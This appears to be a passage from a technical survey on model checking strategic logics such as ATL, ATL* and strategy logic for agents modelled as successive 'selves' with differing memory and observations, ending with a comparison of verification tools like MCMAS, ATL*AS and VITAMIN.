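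Limiting agents' memory makes model checking decidable only if the limit is fixed in advance. Berthon and colleagues note that the problem is decidable for agents with bounded memory, but Gurov and colleagues report that it is undecidable for coalitions whose members may use any finite amount of memory. If selves communicate through notes, this suggests that the modeller should set a maximum length for any note one self passes to the next.

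### Selves who inherit observations

If every self inherits all earlier observations, the selves together can force exactly the same outcomes as the single agent, so the modeller can check the single agent instead.

This shortcut doesn't cover formulas that treat the selves differently, but many of these fall under a result by Berthon and colleagues. In their version of strategy logic, each quantifier specifies what the strategy can observe. With ∃x:now for "there is a strategy x based on what *now* observes", and A again for "in every outcome", the joint ability of the two selves is

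∃x:now ∃y:later (now,x)(later,y) A F good

A formula and a model together form a *hierarchical instance* if the observations never become coarser as one moves inwards through the formula. This holds here if *later* can tell apart every pair of states that *now* can. Berthon and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable for all hierarchical instances, but the time it takes can still be a tower of exponentials, depending on the structure of the formula.

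One of their examples closely resembles a series of selves who learn more and more. An agent starts with the lowest security clearance and can gain higher ones, each revealing more of the system. It has to reach its goal, possibly by first obtaining a higher clearance and then choosing a new strategy with the extra information. The inner quantifiers belong to the higher levels, so the instance is hierarchical.

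In another example, which resembles forgetting, a controller uses several sensors to keep a system safe, and if one fails, it has to switch to a strategy that uses only the others. This inner strategy has less information than the outer one, so the instance is not hierarchical.

A forgetful *later* isn't always a problem, though. In the formula for joint ability, the two "there is" quantifiers are next to each other, so the modeller can swap them. If *later* sees strictly less than *now*, putting *later*'s strategy first makes the instance hierarchical. The swap is impossible when *later* chooses a new strategy partway through the play, as the controller does. It also doesn't help when each self sees something the other can't, like the shop's two versions.

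If the selves remember their own moves, each later self must also inherit a record of the earlier selves' moves. Berthon and colleagues point out that a better-informed player must in this case see the moves of the less informed one. A reviewer who inherits all of last week's reading notes but no record of last week's decisions may therefore fail the test.

The result also gives an algorithm for deciding, when observations are hierarchical, whether a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies exists, including one between the selves of a single agent. In related work, *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves decidability for ATL\* in games with hierarchical observation and for hierarchical instances of ATL\* with strategy contexts.

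### Tools

No existing tool in this literature has a built-in way to represent a self, so the modeller has to enter each self as an ordinary player. The main tools differ in the models and logics they accept.

| Tool | Input | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | compact descriptions | ATL |
| MCMAS-SLK | compact descriptions | strategy logic with knowledge, for memoryless players with imperfect information |
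| MCMAS-SL[1G] | compact descriptions | the one-goal fragment of strategy logic |
| ATL*AS | concurrent game structures | ATL*, for infinite or finite plays |
| VITAMIN | several kinds of model, with or without separate players | depends on the module |
| STV | systems whose parts run asynchronously | abilities of memoryless players with imperfect information |

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) introduced ATL*AS, the first tool for the whole of ATL*. Users previously had to translate their formulas into the one-goal fragment of strategy logic. They found that the tool's symbolic version, which represents sets of states with diagrams of Boolean functions, performed much better than one that lists the states one by one. Finite plays are faster to check than infinite ones, although both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. Finite plays also suit an agent with a fixed horizon,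 since a play can end after the last self has moved.

*VITAMIN* (2024) describes a modular framework that accepts ordinary transition systems, concurrent game structures, and interpreted systems, which describe each player's local state. One of its modules checks natural strategic ability, which a coalition has only if it can achieve its goal with sufficiently simple strategies. In the tests reported in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024), response times stayed about the same even for models with millions of states. They depended mainly on the permitted complexity of the strategies and on the number of players in the coalition, which increases when an agent is split into several players. False formulas took longer than true ones because the program has to try every strategy up to the complexity limit before it can reject a formula.

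The closest match for selves with different kinds of memory is the prototype by Zhang and colleagues. It builds on MCMAS and gives each player its own kind of information and recall. Their algorithms exclude players who combine imperfect information with perfect recall. Without such players, model checking needs at most polynomial memory for ATL and is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*.

In 2024, Gurov and colleagues knew of no available implementation for that excluded combination. They proposed a method that converts some of these problems into games with perfect information. Its positive answers are reliable, but it can miss strategies that exist, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the selves lack the ability.
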